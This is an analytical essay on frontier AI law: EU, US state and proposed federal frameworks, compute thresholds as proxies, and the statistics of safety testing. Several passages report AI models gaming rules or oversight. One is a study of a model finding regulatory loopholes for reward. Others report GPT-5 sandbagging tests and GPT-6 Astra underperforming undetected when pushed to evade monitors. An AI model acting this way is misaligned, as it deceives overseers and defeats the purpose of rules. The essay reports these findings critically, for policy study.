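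These grounds have limits, though. "State of the art" is a comparison with what others can do, so if nobody has a reliable test for some danger, the best available test meets the standard even though it is unreliable. The AI Office also needs people who can tell a good justification from a poor one. The experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter backed a proposal to enlarge the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff, and warned that its employees were too busy with urgent deadlines to follow frontier developments.

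The EU therefore comes closest of the four to requiring that the model itself be safe. Compliance there should show that the developer judged the risks acceptable by criteria it could defend. That is stronger evidence of safety than a developer keeping its promises, but it still depends on the quality of the criteria and tests.

### Keeping a promise, and changing it

Under the three state laws, a developer that complies with its framework has shown that it kept its own promises. Treating that compliance as evidence of safety is circular, because the developer chose the standard it met.

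Imagine two developers whose new models both raise novices' success rate on a dangerous laboratory task from 10% to 25%. Developer A's framework forbids release if the rate exceeds 20%. Developer B's framework requires senior managers to "carefully consider" any increase. To comply, A must withhold its model, but B can release its equally dangerous model once its managers have considered the increase.

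A developer worried about penalties therefore has a reason to promise less, or more vaguely. Publicity creates some pressure the other way, because customers, researchers and journalists can compare the two frameworks and criticise B's. B may care more about that criticism than about a $1 million fine. Developers also face greater penalties for breaking promises than they did when frameworks were purely voluntary. These pressures help, but they don't require B to adopt A's limit.

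A can also get around its limit by amending its framework. In all three states, a developer that makes a material change must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Suppose A receives its test result on Monday. On Tuesday it raises the limit to 30% and publishes the new framework, with a paragraph explaining that the old limit was too cautious. On Wednesday it releases the model with a summary of the test. The framework provisions set no waiting period, require no approval and set no standard for the justification. Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly complains that California's law lets a company discard a commitment simply by publishing an updated policy.

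A would still face some constraints. Its justification must not be misleading, and anyone could see that A had changed the limit just before the release. The framework must also describe how A revisits and updates it, so if A had promised board approval for any change, skipping the board would be a breach. A might be tempted to use the 30-day allowance to release first and publish later, but the attorney general could then argue that A was still bound by the version already published.

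In Europe, these provisions don't require a signatory to publish such a justification, but it must keep a changelog explaining how and why it changed the framework. The framework must also remain at least state of the art, so if other leading developers still refuse to release above 20%, A's move to 30% would be easier to challenge in Europe than in California.

Banning amendments would be a mistake because new evidence might show that even a 15% success rate is dangerous, or that the laboratory task measures the wrong skill. A law could let developers tighten a commitment immediately but require outside review before they loosen one, though it would have to address changes that are hard to classify, such as replacing one test with another. None of the three state laws distinguishes between tightening and loosening a commitment.

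### How strong are the frameworks?

If the laws mostly enforce the frameworks developers write for themselves, a great deal depends on the quality of those frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they organise responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%.

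These percentages are scores for documents, so a score of 35% doesn't measure the probability that a model is safe. A careful company may do more than it writes down, especially if it expects penalties for breaking written commitments. Some low scores may also reflect the difficulty of applying methods from older industries to a technology whose failures people understand less well. Still, a duty to follow a framework covers only what the framework contains. The 52% figure also suggests the weaknesses are not confined to a few careless companies.

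Collman, Rogero and Brewer objected more specifically in April 2025 that none of the frameworks stated an acceptable level of residual risk. Without one, nobody can tell whether a company that faithfully follows its framework is accepting a one in a million chance of catastrophe or one in 50. Stating a level would give outsiders a definite figure to dispute, though it would not make the risk any easier to measure.

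Later versions had generally not met this criticism by early 2026. The December 2025 evaluation found that almost no companies set quantitative risk tolerances, and Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that explicit numerical thresholds were still not typical. The European code partly meets the criticism by requiring signatories to state and justify their criteria for accepting risk, but a criterion can describe what a model can do without giving the probability that someone will be harmed. Bengio and colleagues are also uncertain how effective the frameworks are in practice.

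The best argument for loose requirements is that nobody yet knows what the strict ones should be. If a legislature had required a particular multiple-choice biology test a few years ago, developers might still be running it long after every leading model could get full marks. The European chapter describes finding the most effective methods as "an evolving challenge" and encourages providers to find alternatives that are at least as safe and more efficient. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles and moving towards specific rules as knowledge improves.

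Schuett and colleagues, however, want regulators to oversee closely how developers apply the principles. California has adopted the flexibility without much of the oversight, and the Illinois audit will check only whether developers comply. The immaturity of the science is a better reason to leave methods open than to leave goals open. A legislature that can't tell which biology test is best can still decide how large a risk of an epidemic is too large. It may then find that no test can show whether a model meets that limit, but that would be useful to know before the model is released.

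### The FRONTIER Act separates two judgments

A bill in the US Congress would have different people decide whether a developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July 2026, and it remains a proposal. It would require a compliance audit for "large" developers and add an adequacy assessment for "very large" ones:

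| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered, by totals over the past 36 months | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending |
| Reviewer | A competent and financially independent third party | A licensed independent verification organization |
| Frequency | Every year | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |
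| Matter to decide | Whether the developer substantially complied with its framework | Whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level |

In the earlier example, an auditor would find that Developer B's managers had held their meeting and carefully considered the increase. The verification organization could accept that finding and still conclude that careful consideration does not protect against a model that helps people make weapons.

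Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would also set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. Developers could still amend their frameworks and publish a justification within 30 days, as under the state laws, but the amended frameworks would have to meet the minimum requirements. A verification organization that found its earlier approval no longer valid would have to report this within seven days.

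Much depends on what "acceptable" means. The bill defines it as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. One natural way to read this is as a comparison of expected values. If *B* is the expected benefit, *L* is the loss in a catastrophe and *p* is the probability of that catastrophe, the model is acceptable when:

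*p* < *B* / *L*

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. A model with an expected benefit of $100 billion would be acceptable if the chance of catastrophe were below 1%, and a model with an expected benefit of $1 trillion would be acceptable if the chance were below 10%. The standard therefore sets no fixed limit on risk, and a sufficiently useful model could pass with a risk that most people would find alarming. The bill also doesn't say how to weigh deaths against money, or whether it matters that the people who benefit may not be the people harmed. So even a correct finding of adequacy would not mean the model was safe in the ordinary sense.

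The Under Secretary would have some control over how reviewers handle these problems. To get a licence, an organization must submit its proposed tests and methods, and the Under Secretary must find every element of its plan adequate. It can lose the licence if models it has verified turn out to fall short, unless it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. The risk of losing the licence gives reviewers a reason to care about results, although the bill also shields them from most lawsuits.

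The consequences of a bad assessment are less clear. The developer has 14 days to describe the corrective actions it has taken or intends to take. The verification organization then has seven days to say whether they are adequate, and the developer must report to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the assessment. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations such as refusing access or misrepresenting the response. It does not list a finding of inadequacy among the violations, and nothing in the assessment provisions automatically stops the release. The Under Secretary could narrow this gap through the regulations the bill calls for on when corrective action is mandatory.

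The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". Because this power applies to the model itself, a developer could comply with every procedure and still receive an order. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and renewing a final order would require a new finding. The developer could seek a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

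The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A model with a material chance of causing mass deaths next year arguably poses a present risk. If the Secretary and the courts accepted that reading, the emergency power would cover many of the models that a verification organization found inadequate. On a narrower reading, a developer could keep an inadequately protected model on the market while discussing improvements.

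Representative Josh Gottheimer has proposed government review instead. Officials would be more accountable to the public than private organizations that developers hire. But the government would need enough technical staff to do the work, a difficulty the European drafters also warned about.

The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new substantive requirements for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Rep. Trahan's office, which names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of statute the Act targets. The very large developers would face stricter rules than any of those states now imposes. But a developer with $4 billion in revenue over three years would face a compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, and no outside body would have to judge whether its safeguards were adequate.

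## Why a rule can be obeyed and its purpose missed

The FRONTIER Act uses revenue to help decide which developers need an adequacy assessment, though revenue doesn't make a model dangerous. Revenue is a proxy, a measurable quantity or term that a rule uses in place of what it is meant to address. Rich companies can usually afford to build more capable models, and an accountant can check a company's revenue, whereas nobody can look up how dangerous its next model will be. Almost every workable rule relies on proxies. But if the proxy doesn't match the rule's purpose, a developer can obey the rule perfectly and still release the kind of model lawmakers wanted to stop.

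### Purpose, text and effect

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, compares this failure to a familiar one in AI research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They wanted the program to win races, but they rewarded it for scoring points because that was easier to implement. The program scored very well without ever finishing the race, by driving in tight circles and collecting the same power-ups again and again while it crashed into other boats and occasionally caught fire.

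AI safety researchers describe such cases with three "specifications": what the designers ideally want, what they build in, and what the finished system does. The paper matches each to a feature of a legal rule, and the table adds a speed limit as an example.

| AI system | In the boat race | Legal rule | In a speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal specification | Win the race | Purpose | People drive safely |
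| Design specification | Score as many points as possible | Text | "Speed limit 55" |
| Revealed specification | Circle, crash and collect power-ups | Effect, once officials and courts have interpreted and enforced the text | Most drivers stay near 55, in fog as well as sunshine |

A rule is misspecified when its proxy no longer serves the rule's purpose. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the boat program had only its points to guide it, whereas a judge can interpret an unclear word by considering what the legislature was trying to achieve.

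The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer used the example of a 55-mile-per-hour speed limit, meant to keep driving safe, to show that even a good rule fits its purpose loosely. An alert driver on an empty, dry road may be safe at 65, so the limit is over-inclusive, meaning that it forbids some safe driving. It is also under-inclusive because it permits some dangerous driving, such as going 50 in thick fog, which may be reckless. Schauer argues that the limit may still be better than an instruction to "drive safely". The police can measure a car's speed with a radar gun, but they would have to argue about safe driving with every motorist they stopped.

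An under-inclusive rule is a greater threat to any guarantee of safety than an over-inclusive one, because people can comply with it and still cause the harm it is meant to prevent. An over-inclusive rule mostly wastes effort, though it can also lose political support. In 2011, Nevada passed the first US law on driverless cars and defined them so broadly that the law covered new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and write another.

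### Lifeboats and orbital missiles

The *Titanic* sailed in 1912 with more lifeboats than British law required. The Board of Trade's 1894 rules set the number of boats by a ship's tonnage, with a top category of 10,000 tons and above. That was reasonable when the largest liners were about 13,000 tons. The *Titanic* was over 46,000 tons but fell into the same category. According to the official British inquiry into the sinking, the law required boat space for about 960 people. The ship carried 20 boats with space for 1,178 of the 2,201 people on board.

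The owners could exceed the legal requirement by more than a fifth and still have no place for nearly half the people on the ship. The rule used tonnage as a proxy, which had once risen with the requirement for boats. The proxy failed without anyone exploiting it, because ships grew beyond the sizes the table was written for. Officials also had reasons to leave the table unchanged, including that ships were stronger and could summon help by wireless telegraphy. These arguments made the rule's purpose less clear, because if boats only had to ferry people to a rescuing ship, one boat could make several trips.

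A better lifeboat rule would not have saved everyone on the Titanic. Only 711 people survived, though the ship's boats could have taken several hundred more. But the 1914 international convention stopped basing lifeboat requirements on tonnage and required space for everyone on board, which is about as close as a lifeboat rule can get to stating its purpose directly.

The Soviet Union built a weapon to exploit a gap in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, in which it and the United States agreed not to place objects carrying nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts that the Soviet Union soon developed the Fractional Orbital Bombardment System, which sent a missile onto an orbital path and brought it down on its target before it had circled the Earth. On the accepted reading, an object is not "in orbit" until it has completed at least one circuit,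 so the system did not breach the treaty. But it still allowed an attack from space that could evade the American early warning system.

Compliance depended as much on the accepted reading of the text as on the text itself. A missile travelling at orbital speed would keep circling the Earth if nobody fired its braking rocket, so a stricter reader could have said it was in orbit. The United States eventually dealt with the threat by extending its early warning system, and in 1979 the Soviet Union agreed to a ban that explicitly named fractional orbital missiles. For twelve years, a country could keep its promise while holding a weapon of the kind the promise was meant to rule out.

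### The 10²⁶ line

The most important proxy in frontier AI law is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's definition of a frontier model, in section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code, sets the threshold at 10²⁶. It counts the original training run together with "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies. Fine-tuning is further training on more specific material, and reinforcement learning is training by reward, as in the boat race. A company therefore can't stay outside the law by stopping just short of the threshold and then improving the model in a separate round of training. If a model takes 8 × 10²⁵ operations in its first run and another 3 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold.

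Even on this generous count, many leading models now fall short of the law's threshold. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, addressed this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026. He stated that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ operations, and these included models that set new performance records. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. The wording on fine-tuning therefore doesn't bring these models back under the law.

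It doesn't follow that Anthropic has escaped the law. A company becomes a frontier developer in California once it has trained, or started to train, a single model above the line, and a large one if it also passes the revenue test. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that Kaplan's statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models having used more than 10²⁶ operations. If any of them did, Anthropic must have a safety framework. But that duty concerns the developer's frontier models, and a model below the line isn't one, whoever made it. Three invented models from companies with revenue above $500 million show the difference:

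| Model | Training compute | Is the developer covered? | Is the model covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's largest model | 3 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Company A's mid-sized model | 8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Company B's only model | 8 × 10²⁵ | No | No |

Suppose Company A's mid-sized model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. The company could leave the model out of its framework, release it without a published risk assessment and still comply fully with these provisions. It might well test the model anyway, to protect its reputation or because it cares about the result. Kaplan's disclosure undermines the assumption that a model below the threshold must be well behind the frontier, though it is not evidence that any particular Claude model is dangerous.

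According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report, McCandlish similarly said that a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss capable models and had already left an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that lawmakers lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes it easier to believe the recommendation is sincere.

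How long would a lower line last? Suppose that better methods divide the compute needed for a given capability by *g* every year. After *t* years, a developer can get from *C* operations what would have taken *C* × *g*ᵗ at the start. If *g* is 3, then 10²⁶ operations will buy in two years what would cost 9 × 10²⁶ today, and a tenfold cut in the threshold makes up for only about 2.1 years of progress. The value of 3 is only an illustration, but the direction is well established. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* cites a simple image classifier that cost $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Even between OpenAI's flagship models, compute has not always risen with capability: GPT-5 used less of it in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, than its predecessor did, according to Epoch AI estimates in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

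US export controls on supercomputers were meant to keep powerful machines away from countries that might use them to design nuclear weapons. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as one that exceeded 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon passed that limit, so the controls covered them too. The Clinton administration raised the limit six times between 1994 and 2000, to 85,000 million, about 436 times the original. By then buyers could link many permitted computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit would have worked, but controls of this type stayed in force until 2006.

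AI compute thresholds have both problems. Cheaper chips let more companies train models with over 10²⁶ operations, though such models may be ordinary by then, while better methods let developers build dangerous models with less compute than that. Raising the threshold would exempt more harmless models but miss more dangerous ones, and lowering it would do the reverse.

One alternative is to measure something closer to capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits for developers based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and other measurements. Perplexity is usually averaged over tokens, the short pieces into which a model splits text. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. If two models predict a passage equally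 well, each with a total error of 900, the one that splits it into 1,000 tokens has an average error of 0.90, while the one that splits it into 1,300 has an average of 0.69. Only the second falls inside the range of 0.68 to 0.70 where Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities. Dividing the total error by the number of letters instead of tokens would remove this distortion.

More seriously, perplexity doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan stresses. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than its o3 model, but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index of capabilities and GPT-4.5 only 137, according to Radar Digital. The test set-ups differed, so the gap is approximate. Still, a limit on perplexity alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. It would also give developers a reason to shift effort to reinforcement learning, which the limit doesn't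 cover.

### When an AI looks for the gap

Exploiting the wording of the Outer Space Treaty took a missile programme. Finding a loophole in an ordinary regulation is easier, but it has usually required a person with legal knowledge and a motive. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model would find loopholes merely because it received rewards for good outcomes under a set of rules.

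The researchers built 72 simulated settings in fields such as finance, healthcare and immigration. For 32 of them, they took real regulations with known loopholes and deleted the amendments that had later closed them. They planted loopholes in another 20, then moved those planted loopholes into fictional worlds for the last 20. In each setting, the model read the rules and the scoring system and wrote a plan, with no instruction to look for loopholes. A separate model worked out what actions the plan involved, simulated the consequences and scored them. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring plans more likely. Whenever a plan succeeded through a loophole, the system added an amendment to close it, and later plans that broke an amendment received no reward.

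In the 32 settings based on real regulations, the trained model rediscovered an average of 61% of the loopholes that the deleted amendments had closed, and 91% of the strategies it found matched one of those amendments. In a setting based on US drug patents, its early discoveries followed the order of the real reforms, starting with a gap that Congress closed in 2003 and then one that the Supreme Court narrowed in 2013. Its later discoveries corresponded to reforms that were still only bills in 2026.

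Training contributed less to this than the paper's title suggests. When the researchers collected many plans from the untrained model, they recovered 54% of the real loopholes. In the fictional worlds, this method found 61% of the loopholes, compared with 52% for the trained model. Much of the ability apparently existed before training. Some of the real loopholes may also have come from the model's pretraining data, since they had appeared in news reports and policy documents. The fictional worlds partly control for this, and the trained model still found about half the loopholes there. The researchers used a language model to match strategies to amendments, but it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled pairs.

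Attempts to stop the behaviour had little success. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the scoring by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still recovered most of them. It often refused when they asked it directly for weaknesses in the rules, but it almost never refused to write the best-scoring plan. When they asked it to criticise its own strategies, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. In five settings that they ran for 100 rounds instead of 10, the model kept finding loopholes, partly because many of the new amendments changed how a strategy could be worded but didn't block its underlying mechanism. A language model wrote those amendments, so human drafters might do better. The researchers also didn't test the strongest commercial models, legal review by people or monitoring after the fact.

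These results come from a simulator and don't measure real-world damage, but they suggest how a company might defeat the purpose of a safety rule without anyone there intending to. A manager could ask an AI system for the fastest release schedule that complies with the law, receive one that keeps every model at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, and approve it as good planning. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulation assumes people in the regulated company can foresee and control the risks of what it does. That assumption is less reliable when a person sets the goal and an AI agent chooses how to reach it.

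The same technique could help lawmakers. Liu and colleagues propose running it on a rule before the rule takes effect and having experts check the loopholes it finds. This could help lawmakers catch the obvious loopholes, but companies could run the same search on the final text with more computing power and might find ones the lawmakers missed.

### Why lawmakers keep using proxies

These problems don't justify replacing numerical thresholds with a general duty not to build dangerous models. A developer can calculate before training starts whether it will take more than 10²⁶ operations, and an official can check the answer against the company's records. Under a general duty, both would have to guess whether a model was dangerous, and the official's guess would be legally binding.

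The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act shows what can happen when a rule is too broad. The Act makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorised access. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* points out that, read literally, this makes criminals of the hundreds of millions of Americans who share a password or look at social media at work. Prosecutors charged several people for breaking a website's terms of service or an employer's rules before the courts narrowed the law. One appeals court warned that crimes so common and so seldom prosecuted "invite arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement". Broad rules can succeed, as with the Sherman Act of 1890, which simply declares agreements in restraint of trade illegal. But courts have had more than a century to work out what that means, while AI developers need to know this year what the rules require of them.

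A statement of purpose in a law can help a court choose between two readings of an unclear phrase. If the Outer Space Treaty had stated that its aim was to prevent nuclear attack from space, "in orbit" might have covered the Soviet missiles. A statement of purpose helps much less when the wording is clear. In 1992, Congress required makers of digital recording equipment to pay royalties, but it defined digital recordings in a way that left out anything on a computer's hard drive. A court later held that the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied music from hard drives, was exempt. The court recognised that this would "effectively eviscerate" the law but still followed the plain wording. A compute threshold leaves almost no room for interpretation. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is below a threshold of 10²⁶, whatever purpose the law states, so this remedy is weakest for compute, the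 proxy on which AI laws rely most.

Frequent updates work better for rules that set numerical limits. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified two of its chips to fall within the limits and sold them there. In October 2023, the department extended the rule to the modified chips and waived the usual 30-day wait, so the change took effect in less than a week. Despite this quick change, Nvidia had already sold the chips lawfully for about a year. Regular reviews are a slower version of the same remedy, and agencies often treat them as a formality.

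Lawmakers can also use a compute threshold as a first filter and let officials regulate models below it. In the European Union, models above the threshold are only presumed to pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model that used less compute if its capabilities warrant it. Anthropic's proposals similarly combine several measures, including tests of what finished models can do and whether they can escape monitoring. This would narrow the gap shown in Kaplan's figures, because efficient training would no longer be enough to keep a capable model outside the rules. But officials would first have to rely on tests to find out which of the many models below the threshold are dangerous.

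## What passing a safety test can show

A test can prove that a model is dangerous by recording dangerous behaviour, but proving that a model is safe is harder. Even when a developer chooses a sensible evaluation, runs it exactly as its framework prescribes and records the results honestly, how much a pass shows about the model's safety depends on how many trials the developer ran, how often the test misses dangerous models, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, and whether the model behaves the same way outside the test.

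### Ten thousand trials without a failure

Suppose the failure in question is giving usable instructions for a nerve agent, and the model does this in a fraction *p* of relevant requests. If the test requests are independent of each other and resemble real ones, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible at the usual 95% confidence level:

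(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the "rule of three" for drug trials in which nobody suffers a particular side effect. The rule gives a ceiling on the risk. If 300 patients take a drug and none has a stroke, the risk of a stroke could still be as high as 1%. The true risk may be far lower, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that using the ceiling as an estimate can make some side effects look more common than they are.

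Ten thousand trials without a failure leave a failure rate of up to 0.03% possible. If people make 100 million similar requests a day, that rate would mean up to 30,000 failures a day. The real number may be zero, but the test can't distinguish the two cases. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies failure rates by expected use, and observes that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by orders of magnitude in expected failures.

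To lower the ceiling to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million trials without a failure, or three days' worth of real use. If an automated grader catches only half of the failures, the ceiling doubles. It also rises if the developer wants more than 95% confidence. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which tested models on simple mathematics problems, uses a higher confidence level, so zero failures in a million trials still leaves a possible failure rate of up to 5.3 per million.

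When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a test of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. The previous model did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. That is a large improvement for any reasonable number of trials, but a true rate of up to 3% would still be possible if the test had 100 trials, or up to 0.3% if it had 1,000. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

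Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software with a one in a billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, also notes that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

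Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the point in terms of what an observer should believe. If the observer starts with no idea of the failure rate and then watches the software run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

Without other reasons to expect reliability, a system that has run for some number of hours without failing has only an even chance of running that long again without a failure. By the same reasoning, a model that has passed 10,000 trials without a failure has about a one in 10,000 chance of getting through a day of 100 million requests without one. This estimate is far too pessimistic for some failures, because the observer may have good reasons to expect reliability. For example, a model trained on no chemistry is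 unlikely to explain how to make a nerve agent, even on its ten-millionth attempt. But that confidence comes from knowing how the developer built the model, and the test adds little to it.

AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers because they can run trials quickly and in parallel. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that fast testing can solve the problem for software that people rarely use. By their figures, a program that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each input could meet their standard in 16 days. Popular AI models are also quick to test, but they are in constant use, so much of the advantage disappears.

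Extrapolation can reduce the number of trials needed to estimate a rare failure rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measures failures in conditions that make them more common and extends the trend to conditions where they are rare. It compares its estimates with direct counts, one of which found 8 failures in 100,000 runs. The statistical uncertainty grows as the trend is extended further, and the published error bands do not account for the possibility that the trend curves.

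### Requests nobody thought to test

All these calculations assume that the test resembles real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same software can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that engineers had no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. The assumption is especially weak for deliberate misuse, because an attacker searches for a request that works instead of picking one at random. If only one phrasing in a million gets past the safeguards, ordinary users may never find it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and share it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that such attacks can make catastrophic failures significantly more common after release.

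Testers may also not know what kinds of failure to look for. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) treat this like a biologist's problem of estimating how many animals belong to species nobody has seen yet. The classic solution, the Good-Turing estimate, uses the number of species seen exactly once. If 12 kinds of failure have each appeared once in 10,000 sessions, the chance that the next session will bring a new kind is about 12 in 10,000, or 0.12%.

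One new method gives an upper limit on the probability of a new kind of failure after release. A developer can check the limit after every test session and stop when it is low enough. With an ordinary 95% limit, a developer who kept checking and stopped at a favourable moment would be less than 95% sure of the result. On records of real coding sessions, the new method gave tighter limits than a simple Good-Turing calculation. It still requires that the pattern of use after release stay fixed and that its relation to the test be known. It also doesn't measure the severity of a new failure, which could be anything from a misplaced file to a deleted database.

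Developers usually fix the failures they find, which improves the model, but each further improvement takes more testing. Littlewood and Strigini report data from testing a military command system. After 40 failures, the estimated average time to the next one was 289 units, and testing to that point had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the estimated average was 1,054 units, and testing had taken 70 times that long. Testing finds the common faults first and leaves the rare ones for users to find. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so trials passed before the repair are weaker evidence about the repaired version. This matters even more for a language model, because retraining it to fix one answer can change many others.

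### How many dangerous models pass?

A regulator who oversees many releases also needs to know what share of the models that pass are dangerous. That share depends on how common dangerous models are, as in the earlier comparison with criminal trials.

Take 1,000 models and suppose, purely for illustration, that 100 of them are dangerous. The test misses 10% of the dangerous models and passes 95% of the safe ones, so 10 dangerous and 855 safe models pass. The same formula as for the trials, known as Bayes' rule, gives:

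P(dangerous | passed) = (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.01 / 0.865 ≈ 1.2%

The test has done a lot of good, since it has reduced the chance that a released model is dangerous from 10% to 1.2%. But developers keep releasing models. Over 20 independent releases, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 1 − (1 − 0.0116)²⁰, or about 21%. With a less sensitive test, the figures get much worse:

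| Dangerous models that the test misses | Chance that a model that passes is dangerous | Chance of at least one dangerous model in 20 releases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 21% |
| 60% | 6.6% | 74% |
| 95% | 10% | 88% |

In the last row, the test passes 95% of dangerous models and 95% of safe ones, so a pass is no evidence that a model is safe.

Nobody knows how often the tests now in use miss dangerous models. By the rule of three, a test would have to catch 30 out of 30 models already known to be dangerous to show, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than about 10% of such models. Researchers can plant faults in models during training and check whether a test finds them, but these may be easier to find than faults that arise by accident.

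### Measured ability is a lower bound

Researchers call the effort to draw out a model's full ability elicitation, and a test can miss a dangerous model when this effort fails. A model that completes a dangerous task has the ability to do it, but if a model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have worded the task badly, given it the wrong tools or stopped too soon.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) show in *EvalDetectBench* how much wording alone can matter. They gave models conversation transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

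Earlier researchers had picked five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used them to test every model. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues instead searched a pool of 20 questions for the best combination for each model. They chose each combination using a fifth of the transcripts and checked it on the rest. The fixed questions understated ability by up to 0.08, about a sixth of the gap between guessing and a perfect score. For GPT-5.4, the fixed questions worked about as well as the tailored ones, but testers can't know in advance which models a standard set will underrate.

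The gap could be larger for complex tasks, or if testers also gave the model further training, which this study deliberately did not do. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, including letting it use more computing power to answer. A model that fails a dangerous task at release might therefore succeed a year later with better tools. The original result would still accurately record what the model did with the old tools.

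A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* found that GPT-5 sometimes did this in tests to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that when researchers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could underperform without being detected. This is good evidence that monitoring might miss sandbagging, though it doesn't show much about whether Astra would sandbag on its own initiative.

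Scores can also be too high. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that OpenAI found several standard benchmarks in GPT-4's training data, so some of its scores may have partly reflected familiarity with the questions. An inflated score on a test of dangerous knowledge makes a developer too cautious, but on a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, it makes the model look safer than it is.

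### Adapting to the test

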